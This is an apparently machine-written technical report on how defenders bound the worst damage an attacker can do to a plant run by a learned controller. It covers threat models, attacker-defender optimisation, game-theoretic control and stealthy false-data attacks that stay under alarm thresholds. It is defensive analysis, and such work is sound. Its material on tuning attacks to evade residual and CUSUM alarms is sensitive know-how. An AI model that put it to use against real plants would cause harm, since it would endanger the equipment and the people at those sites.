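# Bounding the worst damage an attacker can do to a physical plant run by a learned controller

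## What is being bounded, and against which attacker?

A cyber-physical system is a physical process together with the software that steers it, such as a distillation column and its valve controls, or a power grid and the programs that balance it. Engineers call the physical process the plant and the software the controller. An attacker who gets onto the network between them can falsify the readings sent to the controller or the orders sent to the plant, and so harm machinery and people as well as data. Control engineers have spent about two decades working out how to quantify that harm. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results. Its standard case is a linear plant with a linear controller, which an engineer can describe with a few matrices.

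Some plants are now run by a learned controller, usually a neural network. The network is a chain of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps with thousands of trained coefficients, and nobody can tell from the coefficients how badly it could behave. Whether a defender can still bound the damage an attacker can do depends largely on how much the defender knows about the plant.

### The control loop

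Anand and colleagues use a system of seven connected water tanks as one example. The operator has a level sensor in tank 1 and a controller that sets the inflow to tanks 1 and 2. But the operator wants a steady level in tank 6, which the sensor does not measure.

At each time step, the sensor sends its reading to the controller. A state estimator, a program that runs a model of the plant alongside the real one, estimates the unmeasured levels and predicts the next reading. The controller turns the reading (or the estimate) into a command, and the actuators, here the inflow valves, carry it out. The residual is the difference between the reading received and the reading predicted by the plant model. An alarm sounds when the residual exceeds a set threshold.

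The plant has state x (all seven levels) and receives a command u. Disturbances such as a change in demand are w, and the measurement is y. The plant model x⁺ = f(x, u, w) gives the next state. The controller is a policy π that maps measurements to commands, so u = π(y). An attack is a signal a that the attacker adds somewhere in the loop. In a sensor attack, the command becomes π(y + a), so the controller works as designed but on false readings. In an actuator attack, the plant receives π(y) + a, while the estimator still calculates from the issued command π(y).

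The impact, J, is whatever damage measure the defender has picked. For the tanks, it could be the largest deviation of tank 6 from its set point. The damage need not occur where the sensor is, and in this example it occurs in a tank that has no sensor.

### Learned controllers and where they run

Most learned controllers on real plants are trained with reinforcement learning. The training program tries commands in a simulator, or on a model built from past operating records, and scores each outcome with a numerical reward. It then adjusts the network to raise the expected sum of future rewards, usually giving later rewards less weight.

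A learned controller for a fusion experiment can be small. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained a network to control DIII-D, a tokamak (a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field) in San Diego. Training took less than a day on a small computing cluster. The network has three layers, takes in raw signals from magnetic sensors and coil currents, and issues commands for 18 coils every 250 microseconds. It replaces the step in which conventional control software first works out the shape of the plasma. The controller therefore no longer contains a plant model, so an alarm that relies on a residual would need its own.

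Learned control of fusion plasmas is still experimental. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) reports more than ten plasma discharges in which a learned policy took over vertical control, with average errors of typically 1 to 5 millimetres in the seven analysed. Without control, any vertical displacement of the plasma grows exponentially. In an earlier run of 251 discharges on the same machine, 38% ended in a disruption, and vertical displacement accounted for 77% of the causes the team identified. The standard controller on most tokamaks is still the classical PID controller, a fixed formula in the present error, its running sum and its rate of change. Princeton researchers have built a framework, PACMAN, that joins several learned models in one control loop of about 20 milliseconds. SciTechDaily's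 *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun* describes five experiments with it on a working machine.

Industry has gone further in places. At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, ENEOS Materials uses a learned controller on a column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators there used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* recounts that the company and its supplier Yokogawa trained the policy on a simulator and had operators review its suggestions for six months. They then let it run the column for 35 days in early 2022. Yokogawa (2023) announced formal adoption in March 2023, and by 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years, using about 40% less steam than manual control. Rule-based limits constrain its commands, and the plant's older alarms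 and interlocks stay active. These are the companies' own accounts (Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global coverage), and they concern reliability in normal service. Plant staff told Yokogawa, in *"A world's first" is now routine*, that the controller sometimes makes valve moves no human would think of, and that in the first weeks nervous operators telephoned to ask whether they could switch it off. This matters for security because operators who are used to unexpected but harmless moves have a harder time recognising a malicious one.

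Data-centre cooling is the third setting. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that Meta's engineers have used reinforcement learning to set the supply of cooling air since 2021. A pilot cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4%. Meta has since extended the method to its air-cooled centres, though most of its newest AI centres use liquid cooling, according to its *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (2026). In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained on historical logs instead of using a simulator. Over 2,000 hours of experiments in a commercial data centre, they saved 14 to 21% of cooling energy without breaching any safety limit.

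Google's much-quoted 40% reduction from 2016 may not belong in this history. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning until a public primary source shows that a learned policy, rather than predictive control, ran the plant. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) adds that published savings are often not comparable between sites. The deployments are real, but their benefits are in doubt.

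### Why good average behaviour proves little

Two thousand hours without a violation is reassuring about ordinary operation, though it is weaker evidence than it sounds. If violations occurred at random at a constant rate, that record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly one in 670 hours. Even that limit doesn't apply to an attacker, who does not strike at random.

Training optimises expected reward, which is an average, so a catastrophe that occurs in one run out of ten thousand barely changes it. An attacker who can recreate the conditions of that run can cause the catastrophe every time. Zhan and colleagues, for example, use a reward that subtracts penalties for fan speed and valve opening, and another that rises as the air near the servers passes its temperature limit. This reward discourages overheating but does not forbid it.

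Training also covers only some of the possible inputs. Subbotin and colleagues added random errors to the simulated sensors, with an average of zero and a spread taken from real measurements. This is sensible preparation for noise, but an attacker can push every sensor steadily in one direction. They also found that control was less precise outside the training conditions. A policy trained with short 2-megawatt bursts of heating kept control of a plasma under continuous 7.5-megawatt heating, but with larger deviations until the heating stopped. The decline was gentle in that test, but a few tests cannot show that it would be gentle for every input an attacker might choose.

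The tools used to train a policy can also be inaccurate. Zhan and colleagues note that a policy's estimates of future reward can be too high in situations absent from the data. Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, warn of a related problem: a policy can do well in simulation by exploiting errors in the simulated plant, then fail on the real one. They used an ensemble of 25 learned plant models to reduce that risk. The ensemble makes the policy more robust across plausible plants, but it does not bound the damage a falsified measurement can cause.

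### What the attacker may do

Every damage figure depends on a threat model, which specifies what channels the attacker can alter, by how much, and with what knowledge.

Anand and colleagues represent the choice of channels by marking each sensor and actuator with a one if the attacker controls it and a zero if not. Much of the literature assumes that the attacker controls sensors or actuators but never both, which the review acknowledges is a simplification. An attacker with access to both and full knowledge of the system can mount a covert attack, which is provably undetectable. The number of channels an attack requires also gives some indication of how likely it is. On a standard 14-node test grid, the fewest additional actuators needed to attack one generator without leaving any trace in the residual ranged from two to six, depending on the generator.

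The defender may limit the size of an attack by capping each false value separately, by capping the total energy of the attack signal (the sum of its squares over time), or by relying on physical limits, such as how far a valve can open. Some restraint is necessary because doubling the attack in a linear model doubles its effect, so an attacker with no limit on size and no alarm to avoid can do unlimited damage in the model.

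Duration is easy to overlook. A calculation over a fixed number of steps doesn't cover what happens afterward, and Anand and colleagues find no general guidance on how many steps to use. Long horizons also make the computation unreliable when the plant is close to instability. Methods that cover unlimited time avoid these problems, but those in the review that measure accumulated performance loss have to leave random noise out of the model, because noise alone would make the total loss grow without limit.

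The usual convention is to assume that the attacker knows the plant model, the controller, the alarm and its threshold. For a learned controller, this includes the trained coefficients. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption is useful because an attacker who knows less can do no more damage. The same reasoning applies to every other part of the threat model. For example, a bound proved against three corrupted sensors also holds when only two of those sensors are corrupted, but a bound proved against two does not cover corruption of the third.

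Finally, the defender must decide whether to assume that the attacker has to stay undetected. Many studies consider only stealthy attacks, those that keep the residual below the alarm threshold, on the reasoning that an operator can deal with an attack once the alarm sounds.

An attacker can also block a signal instead of sending false data, which security engineers call denial of service. The controller then receives no value, and the damage depends on how it responds, for instance by holding its last command or switching to a preset one. A defender who wants to bound the damage must therefore include that fallback rule in the model.

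An attacker who corrupts the training data acts before the controller runs and changes the policy π itself, whereas false data and blocked signals leave π as it is and interfere with its inputs or outputs. The exposure is clear when the controller learns only from recorded data. Sonker and colleagues, for example, trained on roughly 18,000 past discharges and no physics simulator. A proof about the finished network still holds if its training data was poisoned, because the proof concerns the network's final coefficients. But if the defender fitted the plant model to the same corrupted record, the proof describes the wrong plant.

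### Proofs and found attacks

Once the threat model is fixed, the worst case is the largest J that any permitted attack can produce. For most systems, nobody can compute it exactly. Anand and colleagues say this is partly because damage is generally a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the attack, so a search for the maximum can get stuck at a point that is higher than its neighbors but not the highest overall.

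For a simple plant, we can calculate the worst case directly. Suppose a tank's level is x centimetres off its set point, the controller removes a tenth of that deviation at every step, and an attacker can shift the level by at most 0.1 cm per step. The next deviation is x⁺ = 0.9x + a, where a is the attacker's shift. The attacker does the most damage by always pushing as hard as possible in the same direction, which drives the deviation towards 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 cm. Random pushes over the same range typically leave the level only about 0.13 cm off, so a test with random noise would understate the worst case by a factor of more than seven.

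Now suppose nobody knows the exact worst case. A tester applies a constant push for ten steps and records a deviation of 0.65 cm. This is a lower bound on the worst case, because an attacker could do the same. A defender who can establish only that the controller removes at least a twentieth of the deviation per step can still prove that no attack causes a deviation above 0.1/0.05 = 2 cm. This is an upper bound, or certificate. The true worst case, 1 cm, lies between the two bounds.

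The certificate proves the tank is safe if it overflows at 3 cm, and the attack already found proves it is unsafe if it overflows at 0.5 cm. If it overflows at 1.5 cm, the tank is in fact safe, but neither result is enough to show this. The tester can raise the lower bound by searching for longer, and the defender can reduce the upper bound by learning more about the plant, but we can't tell from the size of the gap which bound is further from the true worst case. A failed search is evidence of safety only if there is some reason to think the search was good.

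The reachable set is all the plant states that some permitted attack can bring about. In larger systems, its exact shape is usually too irregular to compute, so analysts enclose it in a simpler shape, often an ellipsoid, and use the worst point in that shape as an upper bound on the damage. The bound may be loose because the shape may contain states that no attack can reach. Inner approximations contain only states that some attack can reach.

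Upper and lower bounds bracket the worst-case damage only if they use the same plant model, threat model and measure of damage. The damage done by an attack in a simulator is a lower bound on the worst case in that simulator. To give a lower bound for the real plant, the attack must also work there.

With a neural network in the loop, the 0.9 in the tank example is no longer constant, because how strongly the command corrects a deviation depends on the measurement. Before computing a sum like the one above, the defender needs a figure that holds for all measurements, including those the attacker deliberately chooses.

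## How does a game between attacker and defender yield a damage figure?

A defender can calculate a damage figure without analysing the controller. The defender assumes that the plant's operator will respond to any attack as well as the damaged equipment allows, then looks for the attack that does the most damage despite that response. The resulting figure depends only on the plant model and the threat model.

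Operations researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School built a family of methods on this idea, mainly to plan defences against terrorism. The usual alternative scored each scenario by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the damage it would do. In *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense*, Alderson, Brown and colleagues (2011) object that a fixed probability poorly describes an opponent who studies the defences before choosing a target. They replace the probability with a maximisation, an approach they trace to a 1955 study of how to cut the Soviet railway network.

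### An attacker at the top level

Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, call the basic version an attacker-defender model. In this report's notation it is

maxₐ minᵤ J(a, u),

where a ranges over the attacks in the threat model and u over the commands that remain possible after attack a. The attacker sits at the top (outer) level, chooses first, and anticipates the response. The operator sees the attack and then runs what is left of the system at the lowest possible cost. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with the attacker as leader and the operator as follower.

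Most of these studies represent an attack as a list of components that stop working, whether from explosives or another cause. In *Assessing and Improving Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures and Other Systems*, Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2014) group components that share a power supply or a control system, so that one attack on the shared part disables all of them.

Suppose a town needs 100 units of power and three lines can carry 60, 50 and 40 units. The attacker can cut one line. Cutting the 50-unit or 40-unit line does no harm, because at least 100 units of capacity remain. Cutting the 60-unit line leaves 90 units, so even the best operator falls 10 short, and the damage figure is 10.

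The model assumes that the attacker knows exactly how the operator will respond. Brown and colleagues call this a strong but prudent assumption. The defender may not know how many components the attacker can hit, so Brown and colleagues advise solving the model for a range of numbers. Alderson, Brown and Carlyle did this for the 1955 railway network, which could carry 163,000 tons from one end to the other. Four well-chosen cuts reduced that to about 50,000 tons, and seven reduced it to zero.

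### Solving the two levels together

Trying every attack is easy with three lines, but there are more than 10³⁰ ways to choose ten lines to cut from 5,000, and trying them all would mean solving the operator's problem again for each one.

The attacker's and operator's problems can be combined because the operator's problem is a linear program, meaning that its costs and constraints are all weighted sums. Every linear minimisation has a companion maximisation, its dual, with the same optimal value. Replacing the operator's minimisation with its dual leaves two nested maximisations, which merge into one.

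There is a snag. If an attack removes a line's capacity, the merged problem multiplies the attacker's choices by the dual's variables, which makes it nonlinear. Brown and colleagues therefore leave the capacity in place and charge the operator a penalty for using an attacked line, high enough that using it never pays. For the three lines, the merged problem is then to maximise

100λ − 60β₁ − 50β₂ − 40β₃, subject to βₖ ≥ λ − aₖ.

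Here aₖ is 1 if the attacker cuts line k and 0 otherwise, and at most one aₖ can be 1. λ, which is between 0 and 1, is the value of one more unit of supply, and βₖ, which cannot be negative, is the value of one more unit of capacity on line k. Cutting line 1 lets β₁ fall to zero, and with λ = 1 the result is 100 − 50 − 40 = 10, as before. Standard software can solve large problems of this kind, which combine yes-or-no choices with linear formulas.

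For larger systems, a program can use Benders decomposition, which alternates between the attacker's and operator's levels. It fixes an attack and computes the operator's best response. The resulting damage is a lower bound on the worst case. The program also stores each response. The operator could always reuse a stored response, with any penalties added to the damage, so the best attack against the stored responses gives an upper bound. The program keeps adding responses until the two bounds meet.

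The upper and lower bounds on the worst damage do not always meet in practice. In *Analyzing the Vulnerability of Critical Infrastructure to Attack and Planning Defenses*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005) used a program called VEGA to search a model of part of the US grid with about 5,000 lines and 500 substations. In half an hour it found an attack that left 356 gigawatt-hours of demand unmet over 15 days, about 2.4% of the total. They describe this attack as near-optimal, so the figure is a lower bound on the worst case in their model.

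### Letting the defender move before the attack

Once the worst attack is known, the obvious policy is to protect whatever it would hit. In the town, making the 60 line impossible to cut reduces the best operator's shortfall to zero, because the surviving lines always carry at least 100.

The obvious policy fails on larger systems. Brown and colleagues add a third level, at which the defender first chooses what to harden:

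minₕ maxₐ minᵤ J(h, a, u).

In the defender-attacker-defender model, the defender picks a hardening plan h within a budget, the attacker sees the plan and picks the worst remaining attack, and the operator responds.

They tested it on a standard 48-node grid for reliability studies. The attacker could cut four lines and the defender could harden eight. They priced unmet demand at $1,000 per megawatt-hour. With no defence, the worst attack cost $915,023 an hour. The best defence reduced this to $421,028, though it hardened only two of the four lines in the original worst attack. The attacker's new best plan did not include the other two, because cutting them mattered only in combination with lines that were now hardened.

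Brown and colleagues then simulated a planner who insists on protecting all four original targets and places the remaining four defences as well as possible. The worst attack cost $538,192 an hour, almost 28% more than under the best defence. They also distrust ranked lists of assets to protect, because a list grows one item at a time, but the best set of five assets may share nothing with the best set of four.

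Three-level problems are much harder to solve. In 2005 the group could not solve them for real grids, so it hardened substations in rounds, protecting the targets of the worst attack it found and then searching again. After two rounds and seven hardened substations, the best attack VEGA found left 90 gigawatt-hours of demand unmet, down from 356. The drop is encouraging, but both figures come from near-optimal searches, and hardening in rounds resembles the rule of thumb that did badly on the test grid.

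### What the red teams learned

The group also used these models in exercises. Teams of military officers studying at the school collected public data on a real system, built a model of it and solved for the worst attack or the best defence. Alderson, Brown and colleagues counted more than 150 such exercises by 2011.

Brown and colleagues report that the teams often found everything they needed to plan a devastating attack in public sources, which supports assuming a well-informed attacker. The worst attacks were also hard to guess. In one exercise on an airline's revenue, the best single target was one city's airport, but the best pair of targets was two other cities. A check that removes components one at a time would miss such a pair.

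Road networks proved very robust, but fuel pipelines were fragile. Brown and colleagues warn against judging a network by simple indices, such as how many connections each node has. A defence based on such an index works only if the system is very simple or the attacker uses the same index.

These lessons come from models and student exercises, since nobody carried out the attacks. They are most convincing about the method. For example, anyone can repeat the calculation behind the 28% penalty for the rule of thumb. How well a dollar figure applies to a real grid depends on the operator's model. Alderson, Brown and colleagues insist on models that the industry has already validated, and criticise grid vulnerability studies that ignore the physics of alternating current.

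### When the operator is a learned controller

The attacker-defender model assumes that the operator always makes the best possible decision. Brown and colleagues (2005) see no difficulty in this assumption, and say that a model of an operator who runs the system at, for example, 90% efficiency would be hard to solve and harder to justify.

The question has to be answered when the dispatcher is learned. Suppose a trained policy runs the town's three lines and wastes a tenth of whatever capacity remains. With all lines working, it can deliver 135 units, so the town never notices the waste. Suppose also that an attacker could take over the dispatcher and make it send no power. The shortfalls are then as follows.

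| Line cut | Capacity left | Best operator | Learned dispatcher | Captured dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | 10 | 19 | 100 |
| 50 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 40 | 110 | 0 | 1 | 100 |

The worst case is 10 under the best operator, 19 under the learned dispatcher and 100 under the captured one. This order holds for any plant and any policy, and the proof is short. Fix an attack a, and write π(a) for the commands that the learned policy issues when that attack happens. Those commands can do no less damage than the best available commands and no more than the worst:

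minᵤ J(a, u) ≤ J(a, π(a)) ≤ maxᵤ J(a, u).

Since this is true of every attack, it stays true when we take the largest value of each term over all attacks:

maxₐ minᵤ J(a, u) ≤ maxₐ J(a, π(a)) ≤ maxₐ maxᵤ J(a, u).

The left term is the standard attacker-defender figure, the middle term is the worst damage under the actual policy, and the right term is the damage when the attacker also chooses the commands. The proof requires all three terms to use the same attacks and the same damage measure, and the set of possible commands must include every command the policy could give, however bad. The proof also covers false sensor readings, in which case a includes the falsification and π(a) is what the controller does when it receives those readings.

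So the standard model can understate the worst-case damage when an imperfect learned controller runs the plant. Even an exact solution gives only a lower bound on the damage under that controller. The two figures can be equal even if the policy is imperfect. For example, a dispatcher that wasted capacity only after the loss of the 50 line would fall 10 short in that case, and its worst case would still be 10.

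The advice on what to harden can also be wrong. With the 60 line hardened, the standard model gives a damage of zero, but the learned dispatcher can still fall 10 short when the attacker cuts the 50 line. Another dispatcher might work perfectly except when the 40 line is missing, a situation it never met in training, and then waste 30% of capacity. It would deliver 77 of the 110 units available and fall 23 short. In the standard model, that cut does no damage, and hardening the 60 line would not prevent the shortfall.

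In principle, the defender can put the learned policy into the model in place of the ideal operator. Alderson, Brown and Carlyle allow the operator to be a simulation, a set of prepared responses or a human expert, but caution that such sources put no bound on how much better an undiscovered response might be. That caution matters to someone who wants to know the damage under an ideal operator. A defender with a trained network wants to know the damage under that network, and can compute its response to any given attack by running it. This largely answers the old objection that an imperfect operator is hard to justify, because the policy is a known function and the defender doesn't have to guess at its faults.

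The other half of the objection, that the model would be hard to solve, still stands. A network's commands generally do not minimise any linear objective, so there is no dual to substitute for them. The defender can run the policy against every attack if the list is short. If the list is long, or if the attacker can choose false readings from a continuous range, running cases gives only lower bounds on the worst damage.

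The figure for a captured controller avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the policy. It is a valid upper bound for every controller, but here the bound is the loss of all the town's power, which the defender already knew was possible. The bound is useful only if something restricts the commands that reach the plant.

### Games played at every time step

In the models so far, the attacker strikes once and the operator responds once. In a control loop, both act at every step, and the controller has to respond before observing the attacker's next action.

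Control engineers treat the contest between attacker and defender as a dynamic zero-sum game, in which the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. (Brown and colleagues reserve the term "zero-sum" for games with secret moves.) The damage depends on the order of play. Suppose a plant has two equally important pumps and one guard. If the attacker commits first and the guard can see where, the guard protects that pump and nothing is lost. If the guard commits first, the attacker goes to the other pump and one pump is lost. If both choose in secret by tossing a coin, the expected loss is half a pump.

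Moving second never hurts, which gives the general rule

maxₐ minᵤ J(a, u) ≤ minᵤ maxₐ J(a, u).

Secrecy can help a defender a great deal. Brown and colleagues modelled border patrols near Yuma, Arizona, and found an 11% chance of detecting an intruder who could see two checkpoints, road patrols, sensors and a helicopter. One hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks raised that chance to 60%. They trust the comparison more than the exact percentages, and expect intruders to discover the hidden defences eventually.

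A trained controller commits before the attacker does, since an attacker who obtains its coefficients can study it before choosing an attack. But it commits to a rule for reacting, so its commands can still change in response to the attack. If the controller could detect the attack perfectly, committing first would be no disadvantage, because the designer could specify the best response to each attack in advance. A real controller receives only measurements, some of them false, and must issue the same command whenever two different attacks produce the same measurements. Even the best possible controller may therefore do worse than the ideal operator in the attacker-defender model.

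Sometimes the order of play makes no difference. A saddle point is a controller u\* and an attack a\* such that

J(u\*, a) ≤ J(u\*, a\*) ≤ J(u, a\*)

for every other attack a and controller u. By the left-hand inequality, no attack does more damage than J(u\*, a\*) against this controller, which is an upper bound. By the right-hand one, the attack a\* does at least that much against any controller, so no redesign can improve on the figure.

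### H-infinity control as a game

Robust control had a method of this kind before anyone applied it to cyberattacks. H-infinity control limits the largest ratio of damage energy to disturbance energy. Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard wrote the standard book on treating it as a game. The disturbance becomes an opponent who pays for every unit of energy it uses:

J = ∫ (x² + u² − γ²a²) dt.

The defender chooses u to make J small, and the attacker chooses a to make J large. The number γ sets the penalty for attacking.

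Suppose a tank's deviation x changes at the rate u + a, so that the valve and the attacker push directly against each other. The game has a saddle point if some positive number Z satisfies

1 − Z²(1 − 1/γ²) = 0.

This is the simplest case of a Riccati equation, which for larger plants has matrices in place of numbers. With γ = 2, Z is about 1.15, and the defender's best rule is u = −1.15x. If the tank starts at its set point, the left-hand saddle inequality then guarantees

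∫ (x² + u²) dt ≤ 4 ∫ a² dt.

This certifies that, whatever signal the attacker sends, the damage energy, including the valve's effort, is at most four times the attack energy. For this rule the true worst ratio is 1.75, which a long, steady push approaches, so the certificate is valid but loose. The defender can tighten it by lowering γ until the equation has no solution, which happens here at γ = 1. No controller can guarantee a ratio below 1, because the valve must cancel a steady push with an equal push of its own.

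The guarantee is relative to the size of the attack, so it yields a total damage figure only if the threat model also limits the attack's energy.

### Learning a controller by solving the game

A controller can also learn its part in such a game. Zhou, Vamvoudakis and colleagues (2020), in *A Secure Control Learning Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems*, run an ordinary controller until an alarm indicates an attack. A reinforcement-learning program then uses data from the running plant to approximate the saddle point, alternately improving its estimates of the best commands and the worst attack. Unlike the training methods described earlier, which aim at an average, this one aims at the worst case.

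They prove that the learned policy approaches the true saddle point as the number of iterations and the size of the approximating formulas grow, provided the plant is linear and the data varied enough. In a simulated aircraft with three sensors, the alarm sounded a tenth of a second after the attack on one sensor began, and the learned controller brought the aircraft back to steady flight. That attack was a preset oscillating signal, so the simulation does not show how the controller would perform against the worst attack. They also used γ = 10, which allows damage energy of up to 100 times the attack energy even at the exact saddle point.

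Zhou and colleagues say that the learning step does not need exact knowledge of the plant's dynamics. The alarm still needs that knowledge, because each of its estimators runs a copy of the plant's equations.

The saddle-point inequality applies only to the controller that solves the game. A network trained for another purpose, such as saving steam or cooling energy, need not be that controller, so the inequality gives no guarantee for it.

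### When the attacker knows more

A saddle point normally requires both players to face the same problem. *Data-Driven Robust Control Under Input-Output Stealthy Attacks*, by Bhowmik, Bopardikar and Hespanha, studies a game in which the players face different problems, because the attacker knows the real disturbance acting on the plant while the defender knows only an upper limit on its size.

In this game, the defender has no plant model and works from recorded inputs and outputs. This can be enough for a linear plant, because if the recorded inputs were varied enough, every possible future of the plant is a weighted combination of segments of the record. The defender therefore searches over the weights for commands that keep the cost low under the worst disturbance and attack consistent with the measurements.

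The attacker exploits the gap between the real disturbance and the assumed limit, since any manipulation small enough to fit within that gap looks like ordinary noise. In simulations of a simple position-control problem with the limit fixed at 0.01, the attacker did the most harm when the real disturbance was close to zero and less as it approached the limit. A defender who sets a generous limit to be safe therefore also lets larger manipulations pass as noise.

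Bhowmik and colleagues point out that the usual saddle point does not exist, because the players know different things and work under different constraints. They instead derive conditions for a local Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by making a small change to their own. They also call the defender's solution a security policy, valid whatever the attacker does. But because the equilibrium is local, the conditions only rule out more damaging attacks close to the computed one. Certifying the damage figure would require a further argument that no very different attack does more damage. The method also relies on the recorded data being free of attacks.

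### Larger plants

Computing time is another obstacle. For large linear plants, the usual way to find the worst-case loss is to solve a semidefinite program, an optimisation whose unknowns form a matrix. The number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of states, so a plant with 1,000 states has about 500,000 unknowns.

*Scalable Design of Attack-Resilient Controllers for Positive Systems* (Gurpegui, Anand and Teixeira, 2026) avoids this for positive systems, whose states, such as the amount of water in a tank, never fall below zero. Damage in its model is a weighted sum of the states, and the attacker can falsify each actuator command only by an amount proportional to the states. The worst-case cost is then also a weighted sum of the starting states, with one unknown weight per state, so a plant with 1,000 states has 1,000 unknowns to solve for.

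With one state, we can do the calculation by hand. Suppose a tank's excess level shrinks to 0.9 of its value at each step, and the attacker can add back at most 0.05 of that value. Let p be the total excess over all steps, starting from an excess of one, when the attacker always adds the maximum. Then p = 1 + 0.9p + 0.05p, so p = 20, compared with 10 without an attack.

In this model the attacker's gain at each step is a linear function of the attack, so the best choice is always at one end of the permitted range. Gurpegui and colleagues use this to prove that the worst attack follows a linear rule, even when the attacker may use any nonlinear strategy. Earlier studies often assumed a linear attacker, which left open whether a nonlinear one could do more damage.

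This speed depends on a narrow threat model. The attack must be proportional to the state, so it cannot disturb a tank whose excess level is zero, whereas the attacker in the earlier tank example could. The result also requires linear dynamics and a controller that solves the game, so it cannot be applied directly to a neural network.

The damage figure can also be infinite. Some plants have an unstable zero, so a suitable input can make the internal state grow without limit while the measured output stays at zero. Gurpegui and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the worst attack on such a plant does exactly this. In their three-state example, the state grew by about 4% per step, or roughly fiftyfold over a hundred steps, while the sensor reading did not change.

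## How much damage can an attacker do without raising an alarm?

An attacker who wants to stay undetected has to send false readings that roughly agree with the plant model. This restraint often makes the worst damage finite. Anand and colleagues call the calculation the impact metric:

maximise J(a) over all attacks a, subject to f(r) ≤ τ.

Here r is the residual, f is the alarm test and τ is its threshold. Unlike the attacker-defender model, this problem has no inner minimisation over the operator's commands, because the controller follows a fixed rule that is included in the plant's equations. The result is therefore the damage under the installed controller. A variant adds a small margin to τ for an attacker who accepts some risk of detection.

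### A tank with an alarm

A tank with one sensor shows how the calculation works. Let x be the level in centimetres above the set point, x̂ the estimator's value for it, and a the amount the attacker adds to the reading. Then

x⁺ = 0.9x + u (plant),

x̂⁺ = 0.9x̂ + u + 0.5r (estimator),

u = −0.4x̂ (controller),

r = x + a − x̂ (residual).

An alarm sounds if |r| exceeds 0.2. The tank starts at rest with a correct estimate, and there is no noise.

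Let e = x − x̂ be the estimation error. Subtracting the estimator's equation from the plant's cancels the command and leaves

e⁺ = 0.9e − 0.5r.

The attacker can produce any residual r by choosing a = r − e. A stealthy attacker must keep |r| ≤ 0.2, so each step removes a tenth of the existing error and adds at most 0.1 to its size. The error therefore never exceeds 0.1/0.1 = 1.

Substituting x̂ = x − e into the controller's rule gives

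x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.4e.

Since |e| ≤ 1, the deviation never exceeds 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A steady residual of −0.2 brings the tank as close to 0.8 as the attacker likes, so 0.8 is the exact worst case. At that point the false reading is −0.4 and the estimate is −0.2, so the operator sees a tank slightly below its set point while the real tank is well above it.

In normal operation, the residual r equals the error e, so the estimator removes 60% of any error at each step. Under attack, the residual no longer corrects the error, so the error shrinks only as fast as the tank's own deviations do.

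Every quantity in this calculation is proportional to the threshold. If the alarm sounds at 0.1 instead of 0.2, the error is at most 0.5 and the deviation at most 0.4.

The bound on e does not depend on the controller, because the command cancelled out. It would still be 1 if a neural network chose u, provided the estimator received the same command as the plant. Only the second step, from the estimation error to the level, used the rule u = −0.4x̂.

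### What a tighter alarm costs

The defender can't set the threshold close to zero, because sensor noise would keep setting off the alarm. Suppose the noise in the tank's residual is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the controller runs once a second. The defender then has the following choice of thresholds:

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Worst undetected deviation |
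|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 6 minutes | 0.6 |
| 0.20 | 4.4 hours | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 20 days | 1.0 |

The last column allows for sensor noise, which is part of r, but disturbances to the tank would increase its values. Raising the threshold from 0.15 to 0.25 is tempting for an operator who has never seen an attack, because it makes false alarms nearly 5,000 times rarer and increases the worst case by only two thirds.

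With several sensors, the usual alarm is the chi-squared test, which sounds when

rᵀΣ⁻¹r > τ,

where Σ is the covariance of the residual in normal running. Dividing by Σ means that a given error counts for more on a precise sensor than on a noisy one. With one sensor, the test is the same as a limit on |r|.

Such a test looks at one step at a time, so it misses a small residual that persists. A windowed test adds up the size of the residual over the last several steps. The CUSUM test (short for cumulative sum) keeps two running totals,

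S₊ ← max(0, S₊ + r − b) and S₋ ← max(0, S₋ − r − b),

and sounds when either total exceeds τ. The allowance b stops ordinary noise from building up.

Suppose the tank has a CUSUM alarm with b = 0.1 and τ = 0.5. A steady residual of 0.2, which doesn't trigger the simple alarm, now adds 0.1 to the CUSUM total per step and triggers the alarm at the sixth step. The attacker can still hold the residual at 0.1 forever, which shifts the level by 0.4, and can also raise the total to 0.5 in one burst, which shifts the level by at most another 0.15. The worst-case shift falls from 0.8 to about 0.55. A fair comparison would also require both alarms to have the same false-alarm rate, which may not be true with these settings.

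With noise, an attacker may accept a low probability of detection. In *Optimal Attack Strategies Subject to Detection Constraints Against Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Kar and Moura, 2016), the attacker adds a bias to the residual. If the squared size of the bias, scaled by Σ⁻¹, is at most δ, where δ is less than the alarm threshold τ, then the probability of an alarm at any one step is at most the probability that noise alone pushes the test statistic above (√τ − √δ)². For one sensor with an alarm at three standard deviations and a bias of one standard deviation, this bound is 4.6%. The exact probability is 2.3%, compared with a false-alarm rate of 0.27% when there is no attack.

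The 2.3% chance of an alarm applies at every step, so over 100 steps the chance of at least one alarm is 90% under this attack, compared with 24% without it. An operator who dismisses single alarms but counts them would soon notice the increase. For this reason, some studies define a stealthy attacker as one who keeps the rate of alarms within a limit. Chen and colleagues also solve the strictest case, in which the bias is zero and the attack sets off the alarm no more often than noise does.

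### One linear program per time step

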